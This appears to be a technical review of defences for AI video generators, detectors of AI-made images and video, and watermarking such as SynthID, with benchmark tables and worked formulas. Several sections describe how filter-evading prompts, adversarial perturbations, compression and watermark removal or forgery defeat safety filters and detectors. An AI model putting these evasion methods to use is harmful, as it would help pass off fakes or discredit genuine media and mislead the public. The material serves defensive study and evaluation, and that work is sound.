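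Cao and colleagues measured how often this kind of thing happens. They wrote 130 plainly harmless requests on risky subjects, and their automated labels found harm in 23.8 percent of the resulting streams, compared with 2.7 percent for ordinary requests. They argue that no prompt filter can address such cases even in principle, because the requests don't ask for any harm. That is too strong, since a filter can try to predict what the generator will add. TrajShield, the defence that Zou and colleagues propose, attempts this before the generator makes any frames:

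1. A language model separates the fixed parts of the prompt (the people, place and style) from the events. It describes the events in three stages, a beginning, a middle and an end, and infers any stage that the prompt leaves out. It also notes the user's creative aim.
2. It gives each stage three risk ratings from 0 to 1. One is for harm within the stage, one for escalation since the previous stage, and one for where events seem to be heading. The highest of the three becomes the stage's overall risk.
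3. It finds the earliest stage whose risk exceeds a threshold and rewrites the events from there. The scene and the earlier stages stay the same. If no stage exceeds the threshold, the prompt passes unchanged.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The opening argument might get ratings of 0.1, 0 and 0.4, for an overall risk of 0.4. If the men raise their fists in the next stage and it gets ratings of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, its overall risk is 0.7 and the rewriting starts there. In the rewritten version, the men might keep shouting without touching each other.

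Zou and colleagues tested 700 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, 50 for each of 14 categories. The table gives the percentage that still led to harmful clips on three commercial services, according to an automated judge. Three human annotators produced similar figures.

| Defence | Pixverse 5.5 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.0 | 70.3 | 90.7 |
| Keyword list | 62.3 | 58.7 | 82.4 |
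| Text classifier | 45.9 | 34.6 | 68.3 |
| Plain rewriting by a language model | 31.3 | 42.2 | 51.6 |
| TrajShield | 15.6 | 16.0 | 20.9 |

Plain rewriting is the most informative comparison, because both defences use a language model to change the prompt. On each service, TrajShield left less than half as many harmful clips as plain rewriting did, which suggests that working through the events helps.

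The researchers also used 50 prompts based on SafeWatch, a collection that includes real unsafe videos. Without TrajShield, between 20 and 48 percent of the prompts led to harmful clips, depending on the service. With TrajShield, the rate fell below 6 percent on all six services and to zero on Veo and Sora. With only 50 prompts, a result of zero is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent.

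In a test of TrajShield's separate parts on Kling, another commercial service, the version without the final rewriting step had a 64 percent failure rate for harmful sequences of actions, compared with 28 percent with no added defence. Either the incomplete version made failures much more common, or the two figures aren't comparable.

With TrajShield, a film student who wants the argument to end in a punch may get a shouting match instead. Zou and colleagues found that clips still matched 300 harmless prompts about as well as before, but those prompts described everyday activities, so the test doesn't measure the effect on legitimate fight scenes.

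An output check might catch many of the same clips, because a fight that follows an argument is visible in the frames even though it isn't in the prompt. In Cao and colleagues' tests with prompts that didn't name the harm, the image check at two frames per second let through an average of 2.1 harmful frames, compared with 3.3 for their own defence. They conclude that harm the prompt didn't ask for is mostly visible in a single frame. TrajShield's advantage is that it can steer the clip away from harm before the operator pays to generate it.

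### SafeCA: regulating the model's attention

*SafeCA* works inside the generator. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observed that prompts designed to evade filters produce unusual patterns in cross-attention, the mechanism through which the text affects the picture. When they compared 128 such prompts with 128 harmless ones, the difference in attention patterns grew during denoising and was larger in the deeper layers. SafeCA is therefore designed to intervene early, before the difference builds up.

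To prepare it, the developer runs harmless prompts through the generator and records the typical attention values and how much they vary. SafeCA keeps these records for the first 60 denoising steps and the 16 cross-attention layers where the two kinds of prompt differ most. When a user sends a prompt, it compares the attention a to each piece of text with the recorded mean μ and standard deviation s:

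z = (a − μ) / s

If z exceeds a threshold τ, SafeCA multiplies that piece's influence by

exp(−0.7 · (z − τ))

Suppose the mean is 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.02, and a suspicious piece of text has an attention value of 0.18. Then z is 4. With a threshold of 2, the multiplier is exp(−1.4), or about 0.25.

A further step limits attention to within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. In the example, the upper limit is 0.104, which gives another multiplier of 0.104/0.18, or 0.58. The two multipliers together leave the piece with about 14 percent of its original influence. A final, smaller correction applies if the overall attention pattern is far from those that harmless prompts produce.

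SafeCA thus reduces whatever is unusual, which isn't always harmful. The limit of 0.2 standard deviations is also tight. If attention values follow a bell curve, about 42 percent of those from harmless prompts would exceed it and lose some influence.

Liang and colleagues compared SafeCA with other defences on 280 prompts from T2VSafetyBench. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded and the time each defence needed.

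| Defence | Remaining success | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | – |
| Keyword detection | 45.4 | 0.02 s |
| T2VShield | 29.7 | 17.1 s |
| SafeCA | 23.9 | 0.1 s |

T2VShield rewrites the prompt and also checks the finished video. SafeCA beat it by about six points, which could be due to chance with only 280 prompts, but SafeCA also did better on SafeWatch prompts and in separate tests on two open generators. SafeCA's speed advantage is much clearer. Keyword detection was faster still but stopped only about a sixth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

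SafeCA noticeably changes harmless clips. Clips made with and without it scored 0.34 on a measure of frame-by-frame similarity, where 1 means identical. T2VShield scored 0.38, and keyword detection left the clips unchanged. A low score means that the frames differ, not that the new clip is worse, and SafeCA's clips were about as smooth as the originals.

The full method needs access to the generator's internals, so an outside company can't add it to a commercial service. For such services, Liang and colleagues suggest running SafeCA on an open model to identify suspicious words, then using those words to rewrite the prompt. They show one successful example on Sora, which isn't enough to tell how often this works. They also acknowledge that SafeCA may miss harm that a prompt only implies and that develops over a long sequence.

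### What developers report

Developers' documents say little about harm that depends on the order of events. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2 gives the most detail. OpenAI's safety models check audio transcripts, which could reveal the chant in the news example but not a wordless sound such as a scream. The scene descriptions could record the order of events if they cover enough of the clip. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini Omni Flash doesn't specify whether its filters check single frames or whole clips.

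OpenAI reports that Sora 2's output check blocked 95.1 percent of prohibited clips with violence or gore, but Zou and colleagues found harmful results on the same model for 92 percent of their violence prompts and all of their gore prompts. Different rules may explain part of the gap, since T2VSafetyBench counts any depiction of physical aggression as violence, while OpenAI's figure covers only clips that break its own rules. This explanation is less convincing for explicit sexual content, where Zou and colleagues report harmful results for 96 percent of prompts.

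OpenAI groups its figures by subject, so they don't show whether the check does worse on clips whose frames all look harmless. Reporting the catch rate for these clips separately, along with the corresponding rate of wrongful blocks, would show this.

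## Detectors that look for traces of generation

People are bad at telling generated images from photographs. Das reported for the research group Epoch AI that US adults correctly identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71 percent of the time, but images from generators released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time (*People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*). A trace detector looks in the pixels for evidence that people can't see.

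### What the detectors measure

Early detectors looked for visible mistakes, such as irises of different colours. Generators now make fewer of these, so most detectors rely on fainter patterns.

One such pattern comes from upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small grid of numbers. A common method inserts a zero between neighbouring values and then fills each gap by blending the values on either side. In a row of pixels from a plain grey wall, for example, every pixel might have a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255. Inserting zeros makes the row 100, 0, 100, 0. If the blending adds exactly half of each neighbour, every gap becomes 100 and the wall is plain again. But the network learns its blending weights, and they are rarely exactly half. With a weight of 0.49, the row becomes 100, 98, 100, 98.

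Nobody would notice this stripe, but a program can detect it by adding up the differences over many pixels. In a patch of 10,000 pixels, the total brightness of the brighter half exceeds that of the darker half by 5,000 × 2, or 10,000. In a photograph of the same wall with random camera noise of about three steps per pixel, the same subtraction would typically come within a few hundred of zero. A frequency detector does this for many spacings at once, using the Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into regular waves. As Carlini and Farid (2020) report in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, the developers of one such detector argued that upsampling leaves a common frequency pattern in pictures from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading type of generator before diffusion models.

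Other detectors learn what to look for from labelled examples. In 2020, Wang and colleagues trained a network, now usually called CNNSpot, on 720,000 pictures, half of them genuine and half from a single GAN. They blurred and compressed pictures during training so that the network would learn traces that survive both. CNNSpot had an AUROC of about 0.95 on almost all the generators of the time.

A network trained this way can become too specialised in one generator's traces. A third type of detector takes its features from a large vision model, such as CLIP, without retraining it. Ojha and colleagues' detector, for example, uses CLIP to turn each picture into 768 numbers and trains only a weighted sum of them, much like the simplest output check. Because it has so few weights to learn, the detector is less likely to memorise one generator's quirks. However, CLIP was trained to match pictures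 to captions, so its features may leave out some of the faintest traces.

Reconstruction detectors use the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model. They compress a picture x with its encoder E, restore it with its decoder D and measure the error:

e(x) = |x − D(E(x))|

Some detectors run a picture through a generator's autoencoder and measure how much it changes. A picture made with the same decoder tends to come back nearly unchanged, while a photograph contains fine detail that the decoder can't reproduce, so a small error suggests that the picture is AI-generated. This works best when the detector has the generator's autoencoder or a similar one, which makes it harder to use on commercial generators whose autoencoders are private. Chen and colleagues instead use reconstruction to train a classifier. They pass pictures through a diffusion model to make copies that have the same subject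 but also contain the generator's traces, so the classifier can't use the subject to tell originals from copies.

The motion between video frames provides evidence that no single frame contains. Optical flow estimates how each point moves from one frame to the next. When a camera pans past a brick wall, the bricks should all shift together, and a brick that changes shape or drifts by itself is suspicious. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) describes a detector that combines optical flow with the appearance and frequency patterns of the frames.

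Another video detector, ReStraV, turns each frame into an embedding and measures how sharply the path through these embeddings bends. The cosine similarity of two successive steps gives the angle between them. Successive embeddings at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a straight line, so the angle is 0. If the last one is at (1, 1) instead, the path turns by 90 degrees. A classifier then learns to distinguish real clips from AI-generated ones by their bends and step lengths.

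### New generators

Detectors of all these types can fail on output from generators built after the detector was trained. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested CNNSpot on pictures from four diffusion models, three versions of Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF. The published detector had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. After retraining on pictures from the same four generators, it reached 0.99. The pictures therefore contained detectable traces, but the published version had learned different ones.

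The retrained detector also averaged 0.99 on 11 other generators it hadn't trained on, though several of these are variants of Stable Diffusion. Eddoubi and colleagues suspect that compression, as well as the generator, contributed to the original failure. The AI-made pictures had received the same compression as the genuine ones before the test.

Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfake detection at the University at Buffalo, told the Columbia Journalism Review that detectors go out of date if their training data lacks new types of media. Adding more pictures does not necessarily solve this. *SSAFE* (2026) compares four training sets for a detector built on an unmodified vision model. The last two columns give the percentages of pictures it recognised from an old and a newer generator.

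| Training set | Pictures | Generation methods | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GPT-Image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGIBench | 288,000 | 2 | 90.2 | 72.7 |
| OpenFake | 50,000 | 35 | 70.4 | 100.0 |
| Universal | 50,000 | 28 | 98.4 | 92.7 |
| Curated | 10,000 | 8 | 98.3 | 94.2 |

The detector trained on the largest set did worst on the newer generator, while the one trained on the smallest set, which the researchers had selected carefully, did well on both. It also correctly classified 98.3 percent of genuine photographs as real, including recent smartphone pictures. OpenFake's perfect score may mean that its training pictures included some from GPT-Image-1 or a closely related model.

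Video detectors have more trouble. The detector that uses optical flow correctly classified 86 percent of clips from one generator it hadn't trained on, but its developers say it needs significant improvement on Sora, Veo and Jimeng. On an outside dataset, its accuracy ranged from 97 percent for one category to 37 percent for clips that Stable Video Diffusion had made from a starting image.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also used starting images to build RA-Bench, a large test of video detectors, in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They gave the first frames of 1,830 genuine clips of events such as wars and disasters to nine generators, which produced 16,056 continuations. Each AI-made clip therefore has the same first frame and setting as a genuine one.

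Seven conventional detectors had scored AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on earlier collections. On RA-Bench, their average AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine clips, they caught an average of 2.8 to 7.5 percent of the AI-made ones. Flagging clips at random at the same rate would catch 5 percent. The earlier collections contained different material, so the drop can't be attributed to newer generators alone. The earlier scores were also a poor predictor of which detector would do best on RA-Bench.

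A detector with an AUROC far below 0.5 still detects a difference between real and generated clips, but it scores them in the wrong direction. CNNSpot's AUROC was 0.16 on clips that one generator, Wan2.2, made from text without a starting image, so reversing its verdicts would have given 0.84. With a starting image, the AUROC was 0.36, which is closer to chance. An operator can't exploit a reversed score without labelled clips from the same generator, because the direction varies between generators.

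If the genuine items in a training collection are in one file format and the AI-made ones in another, a detector can score well by recognising the format instead of traces of generation. To prevent this, *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) converts every clip to the same format. Watermarks can have a similar effect. *RobustSora* (2025) reports that for all ten models it tested, the share of AI-made clips recognised fell by 5 to 8 percentage points when the watermarks were removed, so the models had apparently been using the watermarks as well as the traces.

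RA-Bench has a clearer example in Skyra, a language model trained to detect AI video, which receives the time of each frame along with the picture. RA-Bench tested two versions of Skyra on 633 AI-made clips that five people had all judged real, paired with their genuine originals. The two versions had a balanced accuracy of 72.0 and 74.5 percent. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of each group that a detector gets right, so guessing scores 50 percent.) When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with plain frame numbers, both versions fell to 53.7 percent, so most of their advantage over guessing had come from the times rather than the pictures.

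A narrower task can make detection easier. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) describes a detector for faked videos of a particular person. It learns how that person's face moves during speech and measures how poorly a suspect clip matches those movements. It had an average AUROC of 0.94 on videos made with Sora 2, on which earlier detectors failed. The method suits a broadcaster that wants to protect a head of government from such fakes, but it doesn't help with a clip of an explosion or of someone for whom no reference recordings exist.

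### Compression and resizing

Websites shrink and recompress uploads, which can unintentionally destroy a trace. The stripe on the grey wall disappears if a website halves the picture's width by averaging neighbouring pixels, because every pair of 100 and 98 becomes 99. Compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people are unlikely to miss, and many traces are in that detail. It also adds patterns that a detector can mistake for signs of generation.

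A detector can withstand some compression. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) presents a video detector whose average AUROC on one collection was 0.974 before compression and 0.971 after moderate compression. On a second collection, its AUROC stayed above 0.92 at the strongest compression tested. The results by generator cover older models such as CogVideoX and Veo 2, so they are better evidence about compression than about new generators.

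In RA-Bench, Liang and colleagues tested a more realistic series of changes, simulating what happens to a clip as people share it on social media. They applied the same changes to genuine and AI-made clips. Language models trained as detectors caught an average of 46.0 percent of the AI-made clips before the changes, 29.9 percent after recompression alone, and 1.4 percent after the full series, when they labeled almost everything as genuine. The conventional detectors fell less, from an average AUROC of 0.51 to 0.47, but they were close to guessing even before the changes.

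Benchmarks now cover processing more thoroughly. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes a collection of 294,500 real and AI-generated images, covering 42 generators and 36 kinds of transformation. The organisers ranked the 20 final entries by AUROC on altered and unaltered images together. This combined score favours detectors that perform well overall, but it can hide a severe weakness to one type of processing.

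### Deliberate perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is designed to change the detector's score, so it can alter an image much less than compression does and still have a much larger effect on detection. In 2020, Carlini and Farid used full access to the detector CNNSpot to reduce its AUROC from 0.95 to 0.0005 with changes too small to see. CNNSpot then rated almost every altered picture as more likely to be real than almost every real photograph. Without access, they used a simpler detector of their own to design the changes, and CNNSpot's AUROC still fell to 0.22.

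The detector was also far more fragile than an ordinary image classifier. Reducing an object-recognition network of the same design to guessing takes a change more than 16 times as large. This makes sense because the evidence of generation may be a difference of only one or two brightness levels, whereas an object such as a dog fills much of the picture. Perturbations could also make genuine pictures look AI-made, but they had to be larger.

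The RAID benchmark tests newer detectors in the same way. Eddoubi and colleagues started with 4,800 genuine and 19,200 AI-made pictures. They altered each one with three methods at three budgets, which let each colour value change by at most 8, 16 or 32 steps out of 255. This produced 216,000 adversarial images. They computed the changes against seven detectors together, including CNNSpot, to find changes that would also fool other detectors.

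To test transfer, they attacked each of the seven detectors with changes computed against the other six. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 on unaltered pictures. At the middle budget, the attacks lowered them to between 0.02 and 0.36. Changes computed against a single detector usually worked on others with a similar design, but always left at least one other detector almost unaffected.

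Five detectors that other researchers had trained independently did better on the whole. The table gives their AUROCs at the middle budget.

| Detector | Unaltered | Altered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 25% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 63% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81% |

RAID calls the last column the "attack success rate", but it isn't a share of attempts, as it is in studies of safety filters. It is the relative loss of AUROC:

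(AUROC before − AUROC after) / AUROC before

A loss of 20 percent therefore doesn't mean that one attempt in five succeeded. It can also understate the damage. Effort's score fell from 0.70 to 0.56, and because chance is 0.50, it lost 70 percent of its advantage over guessing. *OmniAID* (2025) introduces the detector with the largest loss and describes it as built on CLIP, like three of the seven detectors used in the attack. This similarity may have helped the changes transfer.

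RAID overstates what an evader would achieve in one respect, because its tests altered the genuine pictures too. Suppose a detector scores genuine pictures at 0.2 and AI-made ones at 0.8, and a perturbation can shift any score by 0.35. If both groups change, the genuine pictures rise to 0.55 and the AI-made ones fall to 0.45, so the AUROC drops from 1 to 0. If only the AI-made pictures change, they still outscore the genuine ones and the AUROC stays at 1. But the AI-made pictures would still pass a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5, so the AUROC doesn't fully describe the risk in either case.

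The drop in detector performance came mostly from the direction of the computed changes. Random noise limited to the same maximum change per colour value reduced the seven detectors' AUROC by an average of 10 to 16 percent, compared with 65 to 87 percent for the computed changes.

The changes are sometimes visible. Eddoubi and colleagues measured how closely each altered picture resembled the original with SSIM, a similarity score for which 1 means identical. The average was 0.85 at the smallest budget, 0.63 at the middle one and 0.47 at the largest. The researchers decline to call any of the changes imperceptible, and someone trying to pass off a picture as a clean photograph might find the larger ones unusable.

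Ordinary processing can also damage a perturbation. Compressing the altered pictures before testing reduced the relative loss for the three CLIP-based detectors at the middle budget from 87–98 percent to 45–67 percent, but helped the other four detectors little. The perturbations weren't designed to survive compression, so this test favours the defence.

### Tests of public tools

Most of these results concern research detectors, but journalists and the public use commercial ones. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many of the tools recognised a simple AI-made picture of two people laughing, but they struggled with a more complex harbour scene. Few could analyse video, and those that could had mixed results. Most tools failed to flag real photographs partly altered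 with AI, including one that the White House had posted. The tools did better on genuine pictures than on fakes. The newspaper gave no overall error rates.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published a smaller test with exact counts, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) used AI to make a lightly retouched and a heavily altered version of each of 15 genuine photographs connected with the Iran war. They submitted all 45 images, including the originals, to five detection tools.

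| Tool | Genuine photographs flagged | Heavily altered versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The fifth tool, Hive, flagged none of the 15 genuine photographs, but with so few photographs its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 18 percent. In RAID's small commercial test, Sightengine and Hive also flagged none of the 50 genuine pictures, but they caught only 66 and 60 percent of the AI-made ones, respectively. Both seem to be set to avoid false alarms even if that means missing more fakes. On perturbed versions of the same AI-made pictures, Sightengine caught none and Hive caught 44 percent.

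The tools flagged between 27 and 93 percent of the retouched photographs, though AI had only improved the lighting and blurred the background. Blachez and colleagues note that the industry has no agreed standard for how much editing makes a picture AI-generated. They also describe a genuine video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café, which Hive rated 96.9 percent likely to be AI-generated, apparently because of a light edit. Social media users cited the result as proof that he was dead.

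General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for these tools. In another test, described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, NewsGuard gave three chatbots 20 Sora clips without Sora's visible logo. Gemini failed to recognise them as AI-made 78 percent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Grok 95 percent.

### Making detectors harder to fool

Retraining detectors on the output of new generators helps them recognise it, and training them on compressed and resized files helps them cope with those changes. Perturbations designed to evade detection are harder to defend against because the attacker can adapt them to the defence.

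Adversarial training includes the attack in the detector's training, much as adversarially trained concept erasure does for generators. The developer solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the detector with weights θ, x is a picture, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The inner search is for the most damaging change δ no larger than ε. Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered pictures. It protects mainly against changes of the type and size used in training.

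Trace detectors are also hard to make robust because a trace can be smaller than the changes an attacker is allowed to make. The stripe on the grey wall is only one brightness step above and below the average, while even RAID's smallest budget allows changes of up to eight steps. Removing the stripe is one of those changes, so a detector that gives the same result after any of them cannot rely on the stripe. Adversarial training can therefore make a detector robust only if the image contains stronger evidence.

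An ensemble combines several detectors, for example by averaging their scores. RAID's results support mixing different designs, because a change computed to fool one detector often barely affects a detector of another type. But this defence is limited, because every held-out detector performed worse on images with changes computed against six detectors together.

Abstention lets a detector decline to answer. A detector can label a picture AI-made above a score of 0.9, genuine below 0.1 and uncertain in between, or a system can give a verdict only if several detectors agree. This reduces errors on difficult pictures but leaves more of them for people to check. In NewsGuard's test, at least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, so a rule requiring all five tools to agree would have given a verdict on only ten. Abstention also gives little protection against perturbations,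 which can produce wrong answers with high confidence. Sightengine's average AI score for RAID's altered pictures was 0.01, well below the 0.1 cut-off in the example above.

Randomised smoothing is the only one of these defences that comes with a proof. The detector makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common verdict. A small change to the original can shift the proportions only slightly, because the noisy copies of the two versions largely overlap. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the verdict stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

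R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common verdict, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. The L2 length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the noise is 0.25, and 90 percent of the noisy copies come out as AI-made and 10 percent as genuine. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

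R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32

No change shorter than 0.32 can alter the verdict, whatever method the attacker uses. (In practice, the detector estimates the probabilities from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 percent.)

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 × 256 × 3, or 196,608, colour values. If each changes by 8/255, RAID's smallest budget, the length of the change is

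(8 / 255) × √196,608 = 13.9

This is about 43 times the certified radius. A change with a length of 0.32, spread evenly over the picture, would alter each value by less than a fifth of one brightness step. The certificate gives no protection against larger changes, which may or may not succeed. More noise would extend the radius if the proportions stayed the same, but noise of 0.25 already amounts to about 64 brightness steps, enough to hide most faint traces. The certificate guarantees that changes within the radius won't alter the verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong.

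### A limit that applies to every detector

Better training can't help if AI-made and genuine media are statistically too similar. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) put a number on this in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They had found that software for paraphrasing text could make detectors miss AI-written passages, and they wanted to know whether a better detector could solve the problem. Their answer depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between the two sources:

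TV = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the AI and the genuine source produce the item x, and the sum covers all possible items. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same item. No detector can have an AUROC above

½ + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, the share of AI-made items that a detector catches can exceed the share of genuine items it wrongly flags by at most TV, and neither share can exceed 1. The formula is the area under the highest curve that these two limits allow. With a TV of 0.5, the maximum area is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it is 0.595, so even the best possible detector would do little better than guessing.

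If paraphrasing software writes more like a person, it lowers the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text, and so lowers the best performance any detector can reach. Sadasivan and colleagues expected the same to happen as language models got better at imitating people.

The formula also holds for pictures, but it doesn't give the value of TV for any real generator. TV can be large even when generated pictures look like photographs. Suppose a generator always gives 20 particular pixels an even brightness value, while in photographs each of these pixels is even half the time, independently of the others. Only about one photograph in a million would match the pattern by chance, so TV would be almost 1, though nobody could see the difference. A picture has hundreds of thousands of colour values in which such regularities can persist, far more than a paragraph has words.

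The bound can also be used to infer a minimum TV from a detector's score. CNNSpot's AUROC of 0.99 after retraining implies that TV was at least 0.86 for the pictures in that test, even though the published version did no better than chance. The low scores in RA-Bench likewise don't prove that the clips lack traces, because the bound limits the best possible detector, which may not have been built.

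No one yet knows how far TV will fall as image generators improve. Processing that treats both kinds of picture alike, such as a website's compression, can lower TV or leave it unchanged but never raise it. In the example, compression would change many of the pixels from even to odd and weaken the pattern. Deliberately perturbing AI-made pictures can also bring them closer to photographs, though it reduces their quality somewhat. However, a viewer with several pictures from the same source has more evidence than the bound for a single picture assumes. A generator's operator can also raise TV by adding a watermark.

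## Watermarks and signed metadata

A trace detector relies on whatever patterns a generator happens to leave. The generator's operator can deliberately provide better evidence by hiding a watermark in the pixels, attaching signed metadata to the file, or keeping a record of its output to check pictures against later. These methods fail in different ways, and none helps with pictures from an operator that doesn't use it.

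### How a watermark is added and read

The simplest watermark is a faint pattern that depends on a secret key. Suppose a picture has a million pixels and the key randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each. To add the mark, the operator brightens every +1 pixel by one step out of 255 and darkens every −1 pixel by one step. To check for the mark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the difference by the pixel's +1 or −1, and adds up the results.

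In an unmarked picture, the products mostly cancel. If brightness typically differs from the average by 40 steps, the total is typically about 40,000 above or below zero. The mark adds 1 for each of the 1,000,000 pixels, so the reader can easily detect it, even though a person can't see a change of one step. Without the key, nobody knows which pixels to add and which to subtract.

The pattern can also carry a message, called a payload. The operator divides the pixels into 48 groups of about 20,800. To write a 1, the operator adds the pattern to a group, and to write a 0, subtracts it. The sign of each group's total gives the bit. The mark contributes about 20,800 to the total and the picture typically about 5,800, so nearly every bit is read correctly.

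Ordinary editing can easily destroy this simple mark. If a website crops a narrow strip from the left edge, every pixel moves, the reader's pattern no longer lines up, and the totals fall back towards zero. Modern watermarks therefore use neural networks that train on edited pictures. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the one that Google DeepMind built. An encoder f adds the mark to a picture x, and a decoder g decides whether a mark is present. Training solves

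min over f and g of the average of [ L(g(T(f(x))), marked) + L(g(T(x)), unmarked) ], with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where T is a random edit, such as a crop or compression, L is the loss, and d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original. The limit ε keeps the mark invisible. A higher limit would make the mark easier to read after heavy editing, but people might notice it. A longer payload also makes the mark either more visible or less robust.

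SynthID adds its mark after the generator finishes the image. Other methods build the mark into the generation process, which can avoid any loss of quality but ties each method to a particular generator. Google wanted one mark for all its present and future models, so that checking an image wouldn't require a different detector for each. But anyone who runs an open model can skip a separate marking step, just as they can skip a filter.

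### How many bits have to match

A reader that expects a known 48-bit code must decide how many matching bits are enough. An unmarked picture matches some of them by luck. If each bit is an independent fair coin flip, the probability of at least 40 matches is

[C(48, 40) + C(48, 41) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. The top line comes to 465,174,935 and the bottom to about 281 trillion, so an unmarked picture passes about 1.7 times in a million.

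Requiring all 48 bits to match would make false positives almost impossible, but a single wrong bit would cause the detector to miss the mark. The table shows how two thresholds perform when each bit has a 90 or 80 percent chance of being correct after editing.

| Matches required | False positives per million | Marked pictures found, 90% of bits correct | Marked pictures found, 80% of bits correct |
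|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 48 | 1.7 | 95% | 36% |
| 36 of 48 | 359 | 99.9% | 85% |

Lowering the threshold by four bits finds far more of the heavily edited pictures but makes false positives about 200 times as common.

The coin-flip assumption can make a watermark look more reliable than it is. Suppose the 48 bits came in pairs that always agreed. An unmarked picture would then need only 20 lucky flips out of 24, which happens about 770 times in a million. Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits in real systems usually don't behave like fair coins, and they recommend measuring false positives on a large collection of unmarked pictures instead. For a new picture, the system calculates

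p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the collection. If four of 99,999 unmarked pictures score as high as the new one, p is 5 in 100,000. Flagging only pictures with a p of 1 in 10,000 or less keeps the false-positive rate at or below that level, as long as the new pictures resemble those in the collection. A matching calculation with marked pictures can show that a score is suspiciously low for a marked one, and the system can decline to give a verdict on unclear cases.

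### Surviving ordinary edits

A useful watermark should survive ordinary editing, resist deliberate removal, and be hard to forge onto a picture that its operator never marked. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other two.

The published evidence for SynthID is strongest on ordinary editing. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, against published watermarks on 10,000 photographs and 30 common edits, including crops, rotations, filters and compression. They set each detector's threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, averaged over the strongest edits. The table shows the percentage of watermarked pictures that each of four detectors found.

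| Watermark | Edits of random strength | Strongest edits | Strongest combinations of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| WAM | 90.6 | 83.4 | 56.0 |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 88.8 | 76.8 | 31.2 |
| StegaStamp | 72.5 | 66.7 | 27.5 |

StegaStamp's average combines uneven results. It was always detected after noise was added, but after only about a quarter of the edits that move pixels, such as crops and rotations. SynthID-O also added the fewest noticeable flaws of the watermarks tested, according to people who rated 1,000 AI-made pictures with and without each one.

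These are Google's own results, and Google chose the edits and their strengths. A watermark tends to do well when its developer tests it on the same kinds of edits used to train it. SynthID-O is also not the version Google uses in its own products. Even so, its lead over the other watermarks is large, particularly when several edits are combined, as often happens when people share a picture.

Reading the whole payload is harder than detecting the mark. SynthID-O's decoder read 99.6 percent of the payload's 136 bits correctly after edits of random strength. If errors were independent, the decoder would read all 136 correctly only about 57 percent of the time (0.9959¹³⁶). Errors probably cluster in the most heavily edited pictures, which would make the true rate higher. An operator can store the same information more than once so a few wrong bits don't matter.

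### Deliberate removal and forgery

An attacker might try to hide Google's watermark from the detector to pass off an AI-made picture as a photograph, or forge the watermark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. Forgery could do more harm, because viewers are likely to treat a positive result as proof, as some did when a trace detector misjudged the Netanyahu video.

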